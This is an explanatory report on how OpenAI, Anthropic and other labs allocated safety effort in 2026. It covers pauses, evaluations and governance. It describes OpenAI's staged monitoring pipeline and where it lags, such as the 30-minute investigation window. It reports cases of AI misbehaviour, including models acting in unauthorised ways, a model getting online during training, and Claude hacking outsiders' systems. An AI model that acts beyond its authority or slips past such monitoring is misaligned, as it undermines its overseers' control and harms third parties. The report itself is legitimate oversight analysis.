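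OpenAI also expanded its alignment work by beginning to apply its main methods at more stages of training. This included rewarding models for honesty about their actions and improving the systems that detect unsafe behaviour. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. These presumably included researchers and compute, but OpenAI's post gives no amount for either.

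A two-week pause can't do much to change safety's share of a year's research compute. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so if the paused training normally took 10% of OpenAI's research compute and safety researchers received every chip it freed, safety's share for the year would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. Research on other models also seems to have taken many of the freed chips, since it made up for most of that month's fall in Astra training research. Some of that work may have been for safety, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown.

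### How the monitoring works

The expanded monitoring is likely to affect OpenAI's compute for longer than the pause. It works in stages:

1. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators that use more compute. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
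3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern.
4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The cheap first stage lets OpenAI watch everything without running the most expensive checks on everything. Suppose the detectors add 2% to the compute used by the activity they watch. They send 6% of it to investigators, which use three times as much compute as the original activity. The total overhead would be:

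2% + 6% × 3 = 20%

These inputs are hypothetical, but 20% is OpenAI's estimate of its actual overhead. If the detectors in this example sent only 3% of activity to the investigators, the overhead would fall to 11%. OpenAI says its real overhead varies a lot between different kinds of training and evaluation.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that the company won't charge customers for this. The monitoring therefore uses compute that OpenAI could otherwise use for research or sell. Although the figure happens to match the one in the 2023 pledge, the two have nothing to do with each other:

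| | 2023 pledge | 2026 monitoring overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on aligning superintelligence | Watching what models do |
| 20% of what | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Inference compute being monitored |
| If OpenAI buys more chips | The amount stays the same | The amount grows if OpenAI monitors more activity |
| Kind of figure | A promise | An estimate of current costs |

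OpenAI could therefore have a 20% monitoring overhead without having kept any part of its promise. The overhead could stay at 20% even during a pause, when there was less activity and so less monitoring. Outsiders can't convert the overhead into a share of OpenAI's compute without knowing how much activity the system covers.

### Delayed and completed releases

Some of OpenAI's delays came at the US government's request. In June 2026, before the slowdown, the Trump administration asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages, approving access customer by customer, because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A delay requested by the government is poor evidence that a lab has changed its own priorities.

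OpenAI itself decided to release Astra. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, a rating OpenAI had never given a model before, and said the model needed stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after the first warning. The rating led to extra safety work but did not delay the release for long.

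Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. By then, demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of compute that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company turning customers away has a strong commercial reason to take chips back from safety research once a pause ends.

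Later that month OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. The delay is better evidence of a sacrifice for safety than a pause early in development, because OpenAI had already paid to train a model it could have sold. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most about two months for a newer version.

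On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* said the company had also resumed frontier training, with stronger defences. By November the company was preparing to let outsiders examine what it called its largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may have been the run it put on hold in August.

### Rules that continued after the pause

In September, OpenAI proposed that safety documentation should come before frontier training runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's wider system of controls over research, internal use and release to customers.

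日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese-language news report, describes some of the rules. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Research systems can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

The 35 seconds covers only the time after a person or an automated system orders a stop. Under the August rules, staff could spend up to 30 minutes investigating an urgent alert before they had to pause the activity. An agent can do a lot in that time, so the automatic stop is especially valuable for a fast breach. It also doesn't depend on an employee being willing to interrupt an expensive run.

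### Dismissals and a resignation

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter the dismissed employees published in response on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor Astra, and said their sudden dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak up. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company told her it was firing her for accessing an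 executive's email, which she said OpenAI had let her do for recruiting.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and violations of its rules on handling information. It didn't link the firings to METR or to the incident. It hasn't disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

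These four people equal about 2% of the roughly 200 safety staff that press reports attributed to OpenAI in March, so their departures barely change the share of its staff working on safety. The departures could still do a lot of damage if they made other employees less willing to report problems or cooperate with auditors. Even with monitoring, people have to investigate alerts honestly and tell senior managers what they find.

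### Assessors inside the company

The three fired employees had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors could see. The company kept working with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
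|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Freedom to set priorities within that run |
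| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, with staff on site |

Embedded assessments give outsiders much more to examine than a finished model. Depending on the assessment, they can study versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring records. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it can publicly explain the limits on its work. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises insights for the public as well as for OpenAI.

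The access still falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

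OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger commitment.

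The rules on publication could also leave gaps in what Apollo reports. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it, such as that managers ignored a warning, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

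According to descriptions by OpenAI and the assessors, none of the four assessments covers how the company divides its compute. METR, for example, could find serious faults in OpenAI's monitoring without learning whether safety research gets 2% or 20% of research compute.

### Whether OpenAI has changed its priorities

OpenAI has kept the promise in its *Preparedness Framework* better than its 20% pledge. The framework required specific action if a dangerous result appeared, and when Astra produced one, the company slowed Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards. The pledge had no agreed method of calculation or schedule, so the superalignment team had little basis for objecting when executives refused its requests. But the framework leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. The company's leaders can reject the safeguards that an internal group recommends, although a board committee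 oversees their decisions.

Since the summer, OpenAI has promised to work with other labs on safety standards, with or without government support, and to push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first shared check to test how well people can monitor a model. It hasn't proposed an exact threshold or explained how a lab would pass. It also says that pausing its own training and evaluations put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is one reason it wants rivals to follow the same rules.

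OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. This could help outsiders judge how fast the models' capabilities are improving, but they would need separate figures to see how much compute goes to safety.

OpenAI almost certainly uses more compute for monitoring than it would have without the August changes, because it now watches more kinds of activity. It has also accepted delays to training and at least one release, and the new controls have stayed in place after the pause ended. There is much less evidence that it has permanently moved compute from capability research to safety research. Training resumed within months, and no published figure shows the company's overall safety share before or after August.

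The 1–2% reported for the superalignment team leaves out OpenAI's other safety work, so it isn't a usable baseline. To show a lasting shift, OpenAI would have to publish its safety share for a period before July 2026 and another well after the pause, using the same definitions. It would also need to report monitoring separately from research, because the total could rise entirely from monitoring more agents while researchers had no more compute for alignment.

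## What Anthropic and the other frontier labs have done

While OpenAI was pausing some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to do the same. Anthropic has delayed a model and turned down sales for safety reasons, but earlier in 2026 it withdrew a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. For Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) and the Chinese labs, most of the evidence is about their published policies rather than how they use their staff and chips.

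### Anthropic's new safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone create a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI companies, described the core of the policy as a pledge that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to keep them safe, "they would stop building them".

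In a post introducing version 3.0 of the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) credited these promises with pushing it to develop better safeguards, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. But it gave several reasons for changing the policy:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
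- Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, governments moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, such as keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour. The goals aren't binding, and the company grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, which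 safeguards it uses and how much risk remains.

The change weakens a mechanism that could have moved effort to safety automatically. Suppose a new model needed a safeguard that would take six months to build. Under a strict if-then policy, Anthropic would have to hold the model back, which would give it a strong reason to put more people and chips on the safeguard. Under the new policy, if the safeguard is only a recommendation for the industry, Anthropic can release the model without it and describe the gap in its next Risk Report.

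Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to comply with, but doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the governance institute GovAI agreed that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worried that other labs would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *responsible scaling policy v3*, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that change is bad or fine.

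That is a good defence of replacing vague thresholds, but a weaker one of dropping the promise to pause, which mattered most when keeping it would be expensive. Anthropic now wants the law to supply some of the pressure to pause. It has asked for the US government to be able to block dangerous models, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

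### Why Anthropic didn't pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI gave details of its slowdown, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July. Its argument about misalignment is roughly this:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
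2. The misbehaviour Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, which Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
4. Anthropic's controls would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway, although it is less confident of this if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive.

Anthropic still raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed lapses, several of which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring. In another, training exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which OpenAI had tried to avoid with its first reasoning model.

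METR examined Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

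The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

If METR is right, the low risk rating may not last. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is low-risk even with poor safeguards, but once a lab trains one that can, that model's safety depends on the safeguards and alignment training that METR found unconvincing.

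METR had much more access for its next two reports. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research.

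Readers can't check that estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. Five days later, in an amendment to its securities filing, the company said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

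Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

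Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and cites information about compute as an example of commercially sensitive material. The evaluators could therefore be the only outsiders who see how the company divides its compute, and they might not be free to publish the figures.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

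METR's reports since then are some evidence that METR is independent, because Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed the findings about its monitoring and early warning threshold. But METR still can't stop a training run, however bad its findings are.

Outside evaluation will also soon be weaker evidence of a lab's own priorities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic committed to outside evaluation in September, before it signed the White House accord.

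### A resignation and two lists

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, shared the concern about extinction. He put the risk above 10% within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk. This was his personal estimate, not the company's position.

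A month later, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz summarises the list each gave. Calvin's included Anthropic's work on its own chips, $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. He also mentioned a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders' systems.

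Amodei listed actions that had lost the company money or political support. Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model, restricted its models' help with biology, backed California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, refused to sell to companies based in China, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He called the chips and compute deals ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

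Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make real sacrifices for safety while the share of its spending that goes to safety falls. This would happen if it turned down $1 billion of sales for safety reasons and also spent an extra $10 billion on capability research. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but the same argument would justify any capability spending needed to keep up.

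Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were large, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. For example, the US government asked the company to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes it twice a year. The July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

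| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Some of these changes may be tiny, because the institute rounds scores down to a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If all seven experts graded every area, and one of them had graded OpenAI one step higher in each (C+ instead of C, for example), its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh looks more substantial.

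The first edition, in 2024, covered only six companies. Anthropic got a C and the rest got D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. Existential safety, or protection against catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, has remained especially weak. Every company got a D or an F for it in the winter edition, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025). The best grade in the summer table is a D+, although the accompanying text gives the highest as C-.

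A grade doesn't measure how much effort a lab puts into safety. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a lab with 20 safety researchers and excellent documentation could outscore one with 500 who work in secret. The Future of Life Institute suggests ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Google DeepMind, for example, could make clear who has the authority to halt a release, which would be useful and take almost no compute. Some improvements would take much more effort, such as building the substantial safety team that the institute wants xAI to have.

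The institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba come largely from China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The scores use evidence collected up to 3 June, so they leave out the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

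### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese labs

The Index's published summary gives no figures for safety headcount or safety's share of compute at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies, and it mentions no releases that they delayed for safety. They may have disclosed this information elsewhere, so its absence from the summary doesn't show that they do little safety work.

Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. However, the Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. Finke reported that some of the lab's safety researchers have said resources are becoming harder to get.

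Meta published a more detailed framework, and it pays outsiders who find certain flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the institute says Meta undermines its whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Google and Meta also joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. Taking part requires some staff time and openness, which is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing a large training run.

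The evidence about SpaceX's AI division is the most negative. The institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team, which fits the press reports of two or three safety staff in March. The company had defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities but had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crossed one.

Of the Chinese companies, Z.ai has built some safety research into its products, and Alibaba's model and security teams both work on safety. Neither they nor DeepSeek had published a full safety framework. The institute criticised all three for relying on government guidance instead of doing more safety research of their own. Their grades don't measure how many people or chips they devote to safety.

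| Lab | Disclosed safety share | Costly action | Movement the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% of research compute, for one week | Delayed Mythos, restricted biology, admitted evaluators | Dropped its promise to pause on its own |
| OpenAI | No overall figure | Paused some training, delayed a model | Abandoned its superalignment team, weakened its pause pledge |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | None known | Weakened its pause pledge |
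| Meta | Unknown | None known | Weakened its pause pledge |
| SpaceX's AI division | Unknown | None known | Fell from D to F in the Index |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Unknown | None known | Z.ai and DeepSeek fell in the Index |

The entries about pause pledges come from the Index, whose reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts". Some of the companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had durably replaced it.

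### Two readings of the same year

People who think the labs are starting to shift toward safety can point to events since June, when the Index stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI held back its largest training run, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators into parts of their work that outsiders rarely see. According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told followers that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety. On that view, a lab shows it is shifting by waiting when its safeguards aren't ready, as OpenAI did.

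Sceptics can reply that safety work has to grow very fast just to keep its share of a lab's resources. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so safety's share of compute would have fallen even if the amount it used had tripled.

AI's help with research makes growth in output equally hard to interpret. In a March survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. If every team shared the gain equally, capability research would speed up as much as safety research.

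The first reading fits events at Anthropic and OpenAI better than it fits the record of the other labs. Even at those two companies, the visible changes mostly concern containing, monitoring and checking new models. A lab can do more of all three without giving safety research a larger share of its research compute, and Anthropic's single week of data can't rule out that possibility.

METR's October finding also suggests that keeping safety's share of spending constant may not be enough. If the models' limited capability was the main protection, safety work that grew only as fast as Anthropic's spending could still fall behind the danger as the models improve.
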